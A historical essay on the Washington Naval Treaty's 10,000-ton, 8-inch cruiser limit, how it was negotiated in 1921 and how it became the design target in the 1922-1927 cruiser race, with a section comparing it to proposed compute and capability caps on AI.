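# Treaty cruisers: how the 10,000-ton, 8-inch limit became a design target, and whether limits on AI would do the same

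## Cruisers, tonnage and the 1922 treaty

Treaty cruisers were warships that five navies built in the 1920s and 1930s to the largest size the Washington Naval Treaty allowed. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed this arms-control agreement on 6 February 1922. It limited cruisers, which were fast, medium-sized warships, to a displacement of 10,000 tons and guns with an 8-inch bore. Before the First World War the average cruiser had displaced less than 5,000 tons and carried a few 6-inch guns, according to *Historical Review of Cruiser Characteristics, Roles and Missions*, a study for the US Navy by Sims, Bosworth and colleagues (2005). The treaty limit was more than twice that displacement, yet within a few years all five signatories were using it as a design target and building 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns.

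Sims and colleagues call the limit "both an upper and lower bound" on cruiser design. The U.S. Naval Institute article *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) gives two reasons for wanting these ships: they were "the biggest and most powerful ships allowed in their class", and other navies had them. The article doesn't separate these reasons, but they imply different causes of the race. If admirals wanted 10,000 tons because the treaty named that figure, the limit set off the race. If they wanted it because a rival had it, the race could have started without the treaty, and the ships might have grown even larger.

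### What a cruiser did

The word "cruiser" goes back to Dutch, Portuguese and French terms for "crossing", as when a ship crosses back and forth outside a harbour it is blockading. By the age of steel and steam, cruisers had several jobs. They scouted for the battle fleet, whose commander otherwise knew little about what lay beyond the horizon. They raided enemy merchant shipping and protected their own from raiders. On distant stations they represented their government, whether by entertaining local dignitaries or by using force against them. Nearly all of these jobs required long range and seaworthiness, and most required speed. A raider had to outrun both the fastest merchant ships and any battleship, and it needed room on board for the crews of the ships it sank.

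In 1911, the British naval theorist Julian Corbett described a division of labour in which the battle fleet wins command of the sea and cruisers use that command to stop the enemy's trade and protect their own. He added that the more numerous cruisers are, and the better suited to preying on trade, the weaker each one will be. A cruiser can watch only one stretch of ocean at a time, so a navy with long trade routes needs many cheap cruisers. By that reasoning, a bigger cruiser is often worse value. The 1931 U.S. Naval Institute article, which builds on Corbett's account, concludes that the 10,000-ton, 8-inch ship was hardly a cruiser in his sense. Apart from its longer range, it was no better than a 6-inch cruiser at sinking merchant ships, and its real use was to destroy other cruisers.

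Capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers, carried the heaviest guns afloat, and battleships also had the armour to withstand them. Sims and colleagues explain why scaling down a battleship would not produce a useful cruiser: its guns could not pierce a battleship's armour, its armour could not stop a battleship's shells, and its shorter hull would make it slower than the battleship it needed to escape. Cruiser designers therefore gave up guns and protection for speed and endurance.

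Size alone did not separate cruisers from battleships. The largest American armoured cruisers of 1905–06 displaced over 15,000 tons and were longer than the battleships of their day. The battlecruiser then combined a battleship's guns with a cruiser's speed. Off the Falkland Islands in December 1914, two battlecruisers destroyed almost all of a German squadron centred on the armoured cruisers *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*. A cruiser that might meet such an opponent had to be able to escape, so navies turned to lighter, faster ships. This left a wide gap between cruisers and capital ships with no natural boundary in it, and the negotiators at Washington had to draw one.

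### Why tons and inches

Fighting power is hard to specify in a treaty because it depends on guns, armour, speed, range, fire control and the skill of the crew. No single number measures all of that, but displacement reflects much of it. A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship, so every gun, armour plate and boiler adds to it. Under a cap on displacement, a designer who wants thicker armour has to take the weight from the guns, engines or hull.

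Calibre, the diameter of the gun's bore, similarly indicates hitting power. A shell's weight grows roughly with the cube of its diameter, so an 8-inch shell weighs about 2.4 times as much as a 6-inch shell of the same shape (8³ ÷ 6³). The heavier shell also keeps its speed better and pierces thicker armour at longer range.

Tonnage and gun calibre were both incomplete measures of a cruiser's fighting power. The U.S. Naval Institute article points out that a ship with 6-inch guns could fire two to three times as many shots a minute as one with the same number of 8-inch guns, which roughly cancelled the difference in shell weight. The article predicted that the 6-inch ship would win a short fight at any range where its shells could penetrate. The limits also did not cover a cruiser's armour, speed, torpedoes or number of guns, so navies could still compete on these within 10,000 tons and 8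 inches.

### What the treaty limited

The treaty's full text is in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's published series of diplomatic papers. For capital ships and aircraft carriers, the treaty set both per-ship limits and a limit on the total tonnage a navy could have in each class. For cruisers, it set only per-ship limits.

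| Type of ship | Largest single ship | Largest gun | Total for each navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 35,000 tons | 16 inches | United States and British Empire 525,000 tons each; Japan 315,000; France and Italy 175,000 each |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons, with two ships per navy allowed up to 33,000 | 8 inches | United States and British Empire 135,000 tons each; Japan 81,000; France and Italy 60,000 each |
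| All other warships, including cruisers | 10,000 tons | 8 inches | None |

The treaty is best known for the ratio of its capital-ship totals, 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. These totals were targets for the fleets that replacement building would eventually produce, and Britain was to keep somewhat more (558,950 tons) in the meantime. The United States wanted to extend the ratio to smaller warships, but the other delegations would not agree.

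Two short articles set the limits on cruisers. Article XI forbade any warship over 10,000 tons other than a capital ship or an aircraft carrier. Article XII forbade guns above 8 inches on any warship laid down from then on, except capital ships. These figures roughly matched the *Hawkins* class, the largest cruisers Britain was then building. The word "cruiser" appears in none of the treaty's articles. The two limits covered cruisers along with other types, including destroyers and submarines, and cruisers were divided into heavy and light only in 1930.

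The treaty counted as a capital ship any future warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun above 8 inches. A navy could therefore build an 11,000-ton cruiser only by giving up battleship tonnage. It would also have had to wait, because the treaty barred new capital ships for ten years from 12 November 1921, apart from two British ships and some French and Italian replacements from 1927. Until late 1931, the most powerful gun-armed ship that the United States or Japan could begin was a 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns. Sims and colleagues write that the treaty made this type of cruiser "a kind of junior capital ship". With so few battleships left, commanders would be reluctant to risk one escorting a convoy or shelling a coast, and large cruisers were the obvious substitute.

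Article XV also applied these limits to warships that yards in the five countries built for other governments, so a British or Italian firm could not sell a 12,000-ton cruiser abroad. Governments had to tell one another the displacement, length, beam and draught of each new capital ship and carrier, but had to do so for a cruiser only if they were building it for a country outside the treaty. The treaty did not provide for inspections.

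### Standard displacement

A ship's weight changes daily as it burns oil and takes on stores, and navies had measured it in different ways. The treaty therefore defined a common measure, standard displacement. This is the weight of the complete ship, fully manned and ready for sea, with all its guns, ammunition, equipment, provisions, fresh water for the crew and stores for war, "but without fuel or reserve feed water on board". (Feed water is what the boilers turn into steam.) A treaty ton is the long ton of 2,240 pounds, or 1,016 kilograms, so the 10,000-ton cruiser limit is 10,160 metric tons.

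Leaving out fuel makes a large difference. The smaller French cruisers of the 1922 *Duguay-Trouin* class displaced 7,250 tons by the standard measure and 9,350 tons with a full load. A cruiser at the treaty limit could likewise weigh well over 10,000 tons at sea without breaking any rule.

Sims and colleagues explain that the treaty left fuel out of a ship's tonnage because American and British ships had to steam much farther than French or Italian ones, and counting fuel would have penalised the two navies for geography. An American cruiser crossing the Pacific would have used much of its allowance on oil, while an Italian cruiser in the Mediterranean could have used the same tons for guns or armour. Longer range still took up some of the allowance, since the steel around the fuel tanks counted. But the exemption first taught designers that they could add weight the treaty didn't count without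 using up the allowance, and that they had to justify every ton it did count.

### A limit on each ship and a limit on the fleet

A limit on the tonnage of each ship, unlike a limit on total tonnage, does not stop a fleet from growing. Suppose two rival navies each have ten cruisers of 6,000 tons, or 60,000 tons per navy. Under a per-ship limit of 10,000 tons, each navy can replace all ten with 10,000-ton ships, for a fleet of 100,000 tons. Either can then add ten more and reach 200,000 tons without any ship exceeding the limit.

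Now suppose they agree instead to limit each navy's cruisers to 60,000 tons in total. Each navy may still build 10,000-ton cruisers, but it can have only six. If it has ten stretches of sea to patrol, four of them go without a ship. Larger ships now mean fewer ships, so a navy with long trade routes may well decide that 6,000 tons is enough. A total limit alone would also permit three 20,000-ton cruisers. Adding the 10,000-ton limit per ship rules those out, and navies still have to choose between larger ships and more of them.

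The capital-ship rules worked this way. The American total of 525,000 tons allowed exactly fifteen battleships of 35,000 tons each, so a navy that wanted more ships had to accept smaller ones. The U.S. Naval Institute article proposed thirty 16,000-ton ships instead, half of them slow and heavily armoured and half fast. Together they would displace 480,000 tons, well within the total allowed.

The 1922 treaty did not limit total cruiser tonnage, so a navy that built smaller cruisers did not gain the right to build more of them. A 7,000-ton cruiser saved money, but it might one day have to face a rival's legal 10,000-ton ship. Cost was the only remaining limit on the number of cruisers and the only remaining reason to choose a smaller one. It was a real constraint, and the treaty's preamble lists relief from "the burdens of competition in armament" among its aims.

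### The question about AI

Governments and researchers now propose limits on artificial intelligence that could likewise become the level every rival builds up to. Most of the proposals would cap either compute or capability. A compute cap bans training any model with more than a stated amount of computation, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and so limits an input, much as a cap on tonnage does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of such plans, lists four that name a figure for an outright ban, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. A capability cap instead limits the result, by banning AI that can do more than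 a stated level. The bill that US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar describe in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Some measures fall between the two kinds. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan sees drawbacks in using loss this way, and the measure does not register what a model learns in its second stage. Compute has a similar weakness. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their threshold to keep improving as algorithms and data improve, so their draft restricts some AI research as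 well as the size of training runs.

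## How the limit of 10,000 tons and 8 inches was chosen

When the Washington conference opened on 12 November 1921, no navy had ordered a 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns, but officers in the United States, Britain and France had all considered one. Some historians and popular accounts say the treaty's figures were arbitrary and served mainly to spare a few large British cruisers. Others say the delegates wrote down the size that cruisers were about to reach anyway. If the second explanation is right, navies did not get the idea for such cruisers from the treaty.

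### Cruiser plans before the conference

Britain's *Hawkins* class was already close to the later treaty cruiser. Britain designed it during the First World War to hunt large German cruisers raiding the ocean trade routes, a threat that never materialised (Lambert 2025, *The British Hawkins Class Cruisers*). The five ships displaced just under 10,000 tons, carried 7.5-inch guns, made about 30 knots and had a long range.

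American cruiser designs also converged on this size. The Naval Historical Center's *Cruiser Preliminary Design Drawings* lists sketches by the US Navy's ship-design bureau. In 1915 the bureau drew 31 scout cruisers, ranging from 4,000 to 32,000 tons and from 6-inch to 16-inch guns. The navy built none of them and chose the much smaller *Omaha* class instead. In October 1919 the bureau drew three versions of a 10,000-ton, 36-knot ship with seven or eight 8-inch guns. Between January and March 1921 it drew nine more cruisers of 8,250 to 12,000 tons, all with 8-inch guns.

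The US Navy wanted 10,000-ton cruisers so that they could operate in the Pacific. *British Cruisers* (Friedman, 2010) reports that the American admiral Henry Mayo told a British visitor in January 1920 that a smaller ship could not carry enough fuel to be of much use there. That year the General Board, the senior officers who advised the US Navy Secretary on ship types, asked for thirty 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns over three years. The government was unenthusiastic, and even a reduced plan for five ships failed in 1921. Japan, meanwhile, had announced four cruisers of over 7,000 tons, the *Furutaka* class, but foreign navies knew no details.

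The French reasoned from what Germany was allowed to build. The Treaty of Versailles (1919) let Germany replace its old battleships with armoured ships of up to 10,000 tons, and it later built the *Deutschland* under this allowance. According to the British naval attaché in Paris, Admiral Grasset argued that France should outdo Germany with ships of 10,000 tons and 7-inch or 8-inch guns. In 1917, German planners had proposed an even larger cruiser of 12,000 tons for service overseas, but the Kaiser thought that too small and recommended 14,000.

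### Dreyer's warning

Mayo's British visitor was Frederic Dreyer, a naval officer and gunnery specialist. He wrote a paper, which Friedman summarises at length, on what to build before the Imperial Conference of 1921, where Britain hoped to persuade the Dominions (Canada, Australia and the other self-governing parts of the empire) to pay for cruisers. Dreyer thought the French argument vicious, because if each navy built a slightly better ship than its rival's, cruisers would keep growing and Britain could no longer afford enough of them. He regretted the *Hawkins* class, which he thought had started the process.

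In July 1918 the Atlantic convoys needed at least seventy ocean escorts, counting both cruisers and armed merchant ships. A worldwide convoy system would have needed about 150. Dreyer therefore wanted smaller ships, and proposed leaving out torpedo tubes and side armour to save weight.

He would not save weight on the guns. A 6-inch gun could reach 20,000 yards, but at that distance only the splashes of 7.5-inch and 8-inch shells were reliably visible, and a crew that cannot see where its shells fall cannot correct its aim. Recent trials also suggested that 6-inch fire could not stop a well-designed light cruiser. Dreyer preferred 8 inches to 7.5 because the larger shell pierced and burst better for little extra weight. He offered five sketches, all with 8-inch guns:

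| Sketch | Displacement (tons) | Speed (knots) | 8-inch guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 31 | 8 |
| B | 8,500 | 32 | 5 |
| C | 7,500 | 35 | 4 |
| D | 7,500 | 32 | 4 |
| E | 7,500 | 25 | 4 |

Sketch A was the answer to the American 10,000-ton ships, if Britain could pay for it. Sketch E could protect a convoy but was too slow to chase an enemy cruiser. Dreyer himself chose a 7,500-ton ship with four guns. He would not go smaller, because this was "the smallest size now advocated by other countries". The navy's Director of Plans objected that Japan's existing cruisers were much smaller. Dreyer replied that the problem was the ships still to come. But he also feared that if Britain matched the largest cruisers planned abroad, other navies would build larger ones. He thought they had already done this in response to the *Hawkins* class.

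The naval staff did not share his preference for small ships. The Deputy Chief of Naval Staff doubted that anything smaller than a *Hawkins* could combine enough range with enough guns. The staff asked the Director of Naval Construction, the navy's chief ship designer, to consider two larger types. One was a 33-knot, 10,000-ton ship with 7.5-inch or 8-inch guns and a range of 5,500 nautical miles at 16 knots. The other was a ship of no more than 15,000 tons, preferably with 10-inch guns.

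His department was too busy with battleships to produce full designs, but its quick estimates showed that the staff was asking for too much. An enlarged *Hawkins* of 11,000 tons might reach 31 knots. Giving it the required range as well would take about 12,000 tons, and reaching 33 knots would take about 12,500. The 10-inch ship would need around 19,000 tons. So before anyone at Washington had proposed a limit, British staff officers wanted a cruiser that would exceed 10,000 tons.

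### The bargaining of December 1921

Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State and chairman of the conference, at first proposed limiting the combined tonnage of cruisers and destroyers, which he grouped as auxiliary craft. The United States and Britain would be allowed 450,000 tons each and Japan 270,000. Submarines had separate limits of 90,000, 90,000 and 54,000 tons. Both sets followed the 5:5:3 ratio that he wanted for capital ships. *Decline of the Dreadnought* (Gamble, 1993) uses the committee minutes and British government papers to trace how this part of the plan failed.

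Britain was lukewarm about limiting cruisers from the start. On 10 December the Foreign Secretary, Lord Curzon, told Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, that Britain accepted a ten-year halt in building capital ships but not cruisers. Curzon would accept some limit on smaller warships if the conference abolished submarines, but otherwise he wanted complete freedom to build them. German submarines had nearly starved Britain during the war, so it wanted to be able to build as many escorts as the threat required. When Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, proposed abolishing submarines on 22 December, none of the other four delegations supported him, which left freedom to build as the only outcome acceptable under Curzon's instructions.

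France then refused the proposed limit on submarines. It had agreed to hold its capital ships to 175,000 tons, but its prime minister, Aristide Briand, had said this did not cover light cruisers, torpedo boats or submarines. On 24 December Hughes suggested 60,000 tons of submarines each for the United States and Britain, with the other three navies keeping what they had, which for France was about 31,000 tons. Admiral de Bon answered that France needed at least 90,000 tons, which meant ninety boats, with only 15 to 20 available for action at any time.

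On the morning of 28 December Albert Sarraut, the French colonial minister, gave his government's final position that France could not accept a limit below 330,000 tons for auxiliary craft and 90,000 for submarines. The first figure was well above what Hughes had offered Japan, although France was to have little more than half of Japan's capital-ship tonnage. Britain's ambassador in Paris believed that France was using the submarine demand to bargain for a British guarantee against German attack. Balfour assumed that France did want the submarines. He asked how 175,000 tons of capital ships could need 90,000 tons of submarines to scout for them, concluded that the submarines were for sinking merchant ships, and reserved Britain's right to build whatever auxiliary craft it thought necessary.

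The United Press Association reported from Washington that Japan's delegate called the failure a misfortune and said he preferred the American limits to unrestricted construction. Hughes concluded that the powers wanted freedom of action and that agreement on a total was not feasible.

France takes most of the blame in this record, but Britain had its own reason to be content with the outcome. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) attributes the breakdown to Britain, which believed it needed 70 cruisers, far more than the United States or Japan wanted it to have. Gamble likewise counts superiority in cruisers among the things Balfour salvaged from the conference. A total limit based on the 5:5:3 ratio would have ended that superiority, and the French demand gave Balfour a public reason to reject such a limit.

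As a fallback, Hughes proposed at the end of the same morning session the per-ship limits that the treaty would adopt for cruisers, 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Lee agreed that cruisers needed an upper limit, since otherwise a navy could build "capital ships in disguise", and said that carriers needed a gun limit for the same reason. De Bon doubted that the size limit was necessary, because he thought the guns alone defined the class. In Gamble's account of the session, nobody explained why the figure should be 10,000 tons and not 8,000 or 12,000.

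The delegates approved the proposal in principle that afternoon and referred it to their governments. The Australian Press Association's *Washington Conference* reported that by 30 December Japan and Italy had formally accepted and the French were waiting for instructions. Admiral Kato of Japan raised the one practical objection, that large merchant ships might also have to be considered for the limit to be effective. France also worried about fast liners becoming cruisers in wartime, according to the Press Association's *Arms of France*. The treaty dealt with this in Article XIV, which barred peacetime preparations to arm merchant ships, except for strengthening their decks to take guns of up to 6 inches.

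At a meeting of naval experts in mid-December, de Bon had already complained during an argument over battleships that limits on total tonnage were artificial because every nation would build the largest ships allowed. On 22 December he said that any battleship France built would displace the full 35,000 tons. Navies could be expected to treat a cruiser limit the same way, but nobody makes that connection in the remarks that Gamble reports from the cruiser debate.

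### Where the figures came from

The *Hawkins* explanation is the common one. The 1931 U.S. Naval Institute article called the cruiser characteristics "arbitrary". Naval Gazing states that the limit was based on the *Hawkins* class, and the Wikipedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* adds that the British suggested it to keep these ships.

The minutes count against that version because they show Hughes proposing both figures. They do not rule it out, since Hughes and Balfour settled other questions in private and a British suggestion could have reached Hughes that way. A larger objection is that the *Hawkins* class hardly needed saving. Hughes's proposal covered only ships "hereafter built", and Lambert writes that the class did not create the 10,000-ton limit and, as existing ships, was unaffected by it. Two of the five, *Frobisher* and *Effingham*, were still unfinished at the end of 1921,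 so a lower limit might have raised awkward questions about completing them. But a lower limit that exempted the whole class would have suited Britain well by leaving it with five cruisers that no rival could legally match, so the other navies had at least as much reason as Britain to want a limit as high as the *Hawkins*.

The class also does not explain the 8-inch gun limit, since its ships carried 7.5-inch guns and a 7.5-inch limit would have spared them. Eight inches was the calibre in all twelve American sketches of 1919–21 and in all five of Dreyer's, and it was the upper of Grasset's two figures.

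There is better evidence that designs were already heading for 10,000 tons and 8 inches, and Friedman reads the plans of 1920–21 that way. But according to Gamble, American displacement figures included fuel and boiler water, which the treaty's standard displacement leaves out, so a ship that the bureau labelled 10,000 tons was lighter than that in treaty terms. In the Naval Historical Center list, most of the bureau's later sketches for cruisers meant to comply with the treaty are marked 11,410 tons, which suggests a difference of roughly 1,400 tons. If the bureau measured displacement the same way in early 1921, eight of that year's nine sketches would have fitted within the treaty limit, and only the 12,000-ton ship would have exceeded it. In that case, the limit was near the top of the range that American designers were considering.

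Hughes's figures match the General Board's 1920 request, but he may not have taken them from the Board. He had already set aside its advice on capital ships. The lecture *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* recounts that Hughes's plan cut the battle fleets to about half the size the Board had proposed, over its protests. Still, if he wanted limits that his own navy would accept, he would have found 10,000 tons and 8 inches in its recent plans.

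These were still only plans. The American government had refused to pay for even five such cruisers, Japan had settled on ships of about 7,000 tons, and Dreyer wanted 7,500. Without a treaty, tight budgets might have kept most cruisers near that size for years. But the British estimates suggest that cruisers might have grown larger, since the staff's requirements led to 12,000 tons or more and only cost would have stopped a navy from building to them. The trend explains why 10,000 tons and 8 inches seemed reasonable to everyone in December 1921, but it does not establish that navies would have built such ships so soon, or in such numbers, without the treaty.

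Once agreed, the limit also weakened Dreyer's case for the smaller ship. He had argued for restraint partly because a large British cruiser might provoke other navies into building larger ones. Under the treaty they could not go above 10,000 tons, so Britain could build to the limit without that risk. His other argument, that Britain needed many cruisers and could not afford many large ones, was as strong as before.

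## The cruiser-building race of 1922 to 1927

For more than two years after the signing, no navy began building a treaty cruiser. Britain and Japan laid down the first ones in 1924, and by June 1927 the five signatories had about 25 under way. Ministers usually defended the ships as replacements for worn-out ones. When critics asked why the replacements had to be so large, they tended to answer that other navies were building to that size.

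### The first programmes

In October 1923 Sir Roger Keyes, the Deputy Chief of Naval Staff, complained at a London banquet that Britain was the only great power without a cruiser programme. According to *Report of the banquet and luncheon given in honour of the representatives* (1923), he wanted new ships of a type "equivalent to those which are being built by other Powers". On that argument, Britain would choose the type of cruiser to match foreign navies and the number according to the age of its own fleet.

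Stanley Baldwin's Conservative government proposed eight cruisers in January 1924, just before it fell. Ramsay MacDonald's Labour government cut the number to five, and MacDonald defended them in the House of Commons on 21 February. He argued that ten cruisers had passed their normal life of 15 years and that 17 more would do so within five years (Hansard, 1924). The light cruisers of the war years were no use on the trade routes, because Britain had designed them for short distances in the North Sea. The royal dockyards were also about to discharge 2,250 men. MacDonald named no rival, and said the five would replace the old County class of long-range cruisers, though he conceded that the navy had scrapped those ships long before.

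The five ships became the *Kent* class. A month later Australia's prime minister announced two more cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns (Australian parliamentary Hansard, *House of Representatives*, 1925).

Baldwin returned to office and in July 1925 announced four more British cruisers for that financial year and three a year after that, some of them a cheaper type of about 8,000 tons. In Hansard (1925) he speaks of "the absence of any naval antagonism between Great Powers", and when an MP asked whether foreign building would affect the programme, he answered that the programme was entirely for replacement. Six days later a Labour speaker in Hansard (1925) called it "just a case of building against other Powers". The government came close to agreeing in July 1926, when an MP asked why Britain could not keep to 7,000 tons, as Japan had recently done. The First Lord of the Admiralty,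 the minister in charge of the navy, replied in Hansard (1926) that Japan had since laid down four 10,000-ton ships, and that given this and Britain's own needs he saw no reason to change the programme.

By his account, Japan laid down two 7,100-ton cruisers in 1923 and two more in 1924. It also laid down two 10,000-ton cruisers in 1924 and two in 1925. All eight were to have 8-inch guns. In another answer in Hansard, the First Lord said he knew of no plans for further 7,100-ton ships. Japan had chosen the smaller size before the Washington conference and moved up to the treaty limit within about a year of starting to build.

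In the United States the case for cruisers rested on equality with Britain. Thomas Butler, chairman of the House Naval Affairs Committee, said in May 1924 that matching the Royal Navy would cost at least $150 million, including eight fast cruisers at $15 million each, according to an MP in Hansard (1924). Butler also hinted that the navy might never build the ships, but said they would make a good argument at the next disarmament conference. A Senate motion held up the cruiser bill in June (Hansard, 1924), and it became law in December. It authorised eight cruisers and six river gunboats (U.S. Naval Institute, *Naval Race*, 1938). By March 1925 Congress had funded two of the eight cruisers, and all eight were due to be started before July 1927 (Hansard, 1925). In December 1926 President Coolidge asked Congress to postpone the last three, hoping for a new agreement among the naval powers,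 Time reported.

France and Italy each had two cruisers under construction in July 1925, by MacDonald's count. In March the First Lord had told the Commons that France was building five, according to Hansard, but that figure probably included the three smaller ships of the *Duguay-Trouin* class. Before the treaty, Admiral Grasset had argued that France needed a 10,000-ton cruiser because of what Germany might build. By 1925 Germany had no such ship, and Italy's was the only navy with the same capital-ship allowance as France's. The French and Italian programmes stayed almost level, which suggests that each country was watching the other.

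| Navy | Programme | Treaty cruisers begun | Position in 1927 | Rival or reason cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Five approved in 1924; four more announced in 1925, then three a year in two sizes | Five in 1924 | 11 building or ordered | Old ships, trade routes and jobs; later Japan |
| Australia | Two announced in March 1924 | Two | Two building | Share in the Empire's defence |
| Japan | Four 7,100-ton ships, then the 10,000-ton type | Two in 1924, two in 1925 | Eight building or planned | No public statement traced |
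| United States | Eight authorised in December 1924 | Two by mid-1927 | Two building | Equality with Britain; range |
| France | Two building by July 1925 | Three by mid-1927 | Three | Germany, before the treaty |
| Italy | Two building by July 1925 | Two | Two | No public statement traced |

*On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* lists 13 ships under construction for the British Empire in 1927, eight under construction or planned by Japan, and two laid down by the United States. In June 1927, as a new naval conference opened at Geneva, Time credited Britain with 14 and Japan with only four. The extra British ship is probably the first of the smaller type. The five *Kents*, the seven cruisers that Hansard (1927) lists as ordered or laid down since December 1924, and the two Australian ships also add up to 14. Time's figure for Japan probably leaves out four ships that Japan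 had planned but not begun.

### How one treaty cruiser led to another

A treaty cruiser's advantage over a smaller one was that it could do damage from farther away. Its shells weighed 250 pounds, according to an article by the British naval writer Archibald Hurd reprinted in the Dunstan Times's *New Cruisers* (1927). A 6-inch shell of the same shape weighs a little over 100 pounds. If both ships were about equally fast, the 6-inch ship could neither close the distance nor escape, so the captain of the 8-inch ship could stay far enough away that his shells would pierce the enemy's plating but the enemy's shells would not pierce his.

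It was possible to overstate this danger. The 1931 U.S. Naval Institute article points out that many light cruisers were faster than the treaty cruisers meant to hunt them, and that a treaty cruiser had to keep "pulling" its punch by staying out of its opponents' effective range. Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's authority on arms limitation, later valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch one because it fired so much faster. But a staff planning a ship for the next 15 or 20 years could not assume that the enemy would come close or that the weather would hide the approach. Its reasoning ran roughly like this:

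1. A rival lays down a 10,000-ton ship with 8-inch guns, or seems likely to.
2. Any 6-inch cruiser may now meet an opponent that can hurt it from a distance at which it cannot reply effectively.
3. The staff can plan to send several small cruisers against each large one, or it can build a ship as strong as the rival's. Several small ships need more crews, and they all have to be in the right place when the enemy appears.
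4. It therefore asks for an equal ship. The treaty forbids a stronger one, and a weaker one would be at a disadvantage for its whole life.
5. The rival has lost its advantage and can regain it only by building more ships of the same type.

A limit on total cruiser tonnage would have forced a trade-off at the fourth step, because larger ships would have meant fewer of them. The 1922 treaty set no such limit, so the only drawback of building larger ships was that they cost more money.

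In the fifth step, the powers moved from competing over the size of their cruisers to competing over the number. *Crippling the Navy*, a 1924 editorial in New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle, predicted this before the first treaty cruiser had been laid down. It argued that cruisers had differed so much in the past that counting them was a poor measure of a fleet's strength. Now all the powers would probably build close to the maximum, so the ships would be much alike and the count would matter. The editorial then cited with alarm an official forecast that by April 1929 Japan would have 40 effective cruisers and Britain 32.

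All of this could happen before any rival ship existed. Britain and Japan laid down their first treaty cruisers in the same year, so neither can have copied a finished one, and Keyes was asking for equivalent ships a year earlier. In 1921 Dreyer had to guess from scattered reports what size other navies favoured. After February 1922 each staff could read in the treaty the largest size a rival was allowed, and planning for that size was the cautious choice. The first ships seem to have been a response to what the treaty permitted, while later ones, such as those the First Lord defended in 1926, seem to have been a response to what rivals had laid down.

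Forecasts of foreign building could also be badly wrong. When the First Lord gave his figures for Japan in 1926, Joseph Kenworthy, an MP and former naval officer, objected that they were much lower than the ones the government had used to win Parliament's support for the programme.

Kenworthy had also attacked the premise of the argument in the debate of February 1924. He said the treaty surely did not make every smaller cruiser obsolete, because if it did, it had made many of the rivals' ships obsolete too. He counted 37 modern British light cruisers, about 20 Japanese and ten American. The logic is sound, but it offered the Admiralty little comfort, because if the new type did make the old ones obsolete, the navy with the most old cruisers had the most to lose. Britain's large lead would shrink to whatever it could build from 1924 onward.

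Two of the designs, Japan's first four cruisers and Britain's cheaper type, were under 10,000 tons but still carried 8-inch guns. Lord Beatty, Britain's First Sea Lord (the navy's senior officer) until July 1927, described the whole British programme from 1925 as one of 8-inch ships, according to the newspaper report *The British Navy*. Navies short of money were thus willing to give up tonnage, and with it some guns, speed or protection, but not calibre. That fits the worry about being outranged, since a smaller ship with 8-inch guns could at least return fire.

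### What a treaty cruiser cost

A treaty cruiser cost between a fifth and two-fifths more than the smaller ships that navies built or considered instead. The comparisons below come from Hansard (1929), Hansard (1934) and the First Lord's answer about Japan, in that order.

| Comparison | Treaty cruiser | Smaller cruiser | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| British estimates, 1929 | £2,180,000 | £1,800,000 (8,400 tons, 8-inch guns) | 21% |
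| *Kent* (1928) and *Neptune* (1934) | £2,084,208 | £1,462,997 (7,000 tons, 6-inch guns) | 42% |
| Japanese ships of the mid-1920s | About 22 million yen | 16–17 million yen (7,100 tons, 8-inch guns) | 29–38% |

*Neptune* was finished six years after *Kent*, when prices were lower, so the 42% is probably too high. Running costs differed by a similar proportion. *Kent* cost £184,000 a year for crew, repairs and other upkeep in 1928, and *Neptune* £133,000 in 1934.

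The treaty cruiser cost no more than the largest cruisers Britain already had. *Frobisher*, of the *Hawkins* class, cost £2,035,915, according to Hansard (1925). Time reported about $10 million for each of the new "super-cruisers", roughly the same amount at the exchange rate of the day. Newspaper figures were sometimes higher. The Auckland Star's *Economists Routed* (1925) gave £3 million a ship, nearly 50% more than *Kent* eventually cost.

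Seven *Kents* cost about as much as ten *Neptunes*, and a total limit of 70,000 tons would have allowed a navy to build either group. A fixed budget should therefore have restrained navies in nearly the same way as a tonnage limit, but budgets were not fixed. In 1925 Winston Churchill, as Chancellor of the Exchequer, resisted the Admiralty's £58 million programme, which also included destroyers, submarines and other vessels. The Auckland Star reported that the advocates of economy had lost, and MacDonald told the Commons that the Admiralty had had its way. A treaty total would have restrained rival navies as well, whereas a finance minister who refuses money for cruisers restrains only his own, and the admirals can respond by pointing to what other countries are building.

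### Range, the battleship ratio and other motives

The United States had a reason to want large cruisers whatever other navies did. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* recounts that Article XIX of the treaty kept the country from adding bases or defences in the Pacific beyond Hawaii. Its ships would therefore have to cross the ocean without new bases on the far side. The 1931 article estimates that Britain, with fuelling stations along the main trade routes, could work efficiently with cruisers of 6,500 tons, while the United States needed at least 9,000. It adds that a ship of that size "might just as well carry 8-inch guns". On this reasoning, the American navy would have wanted something close to a treaty cruiser even without a treaty, and its plans of 1919–21 also suggest this.

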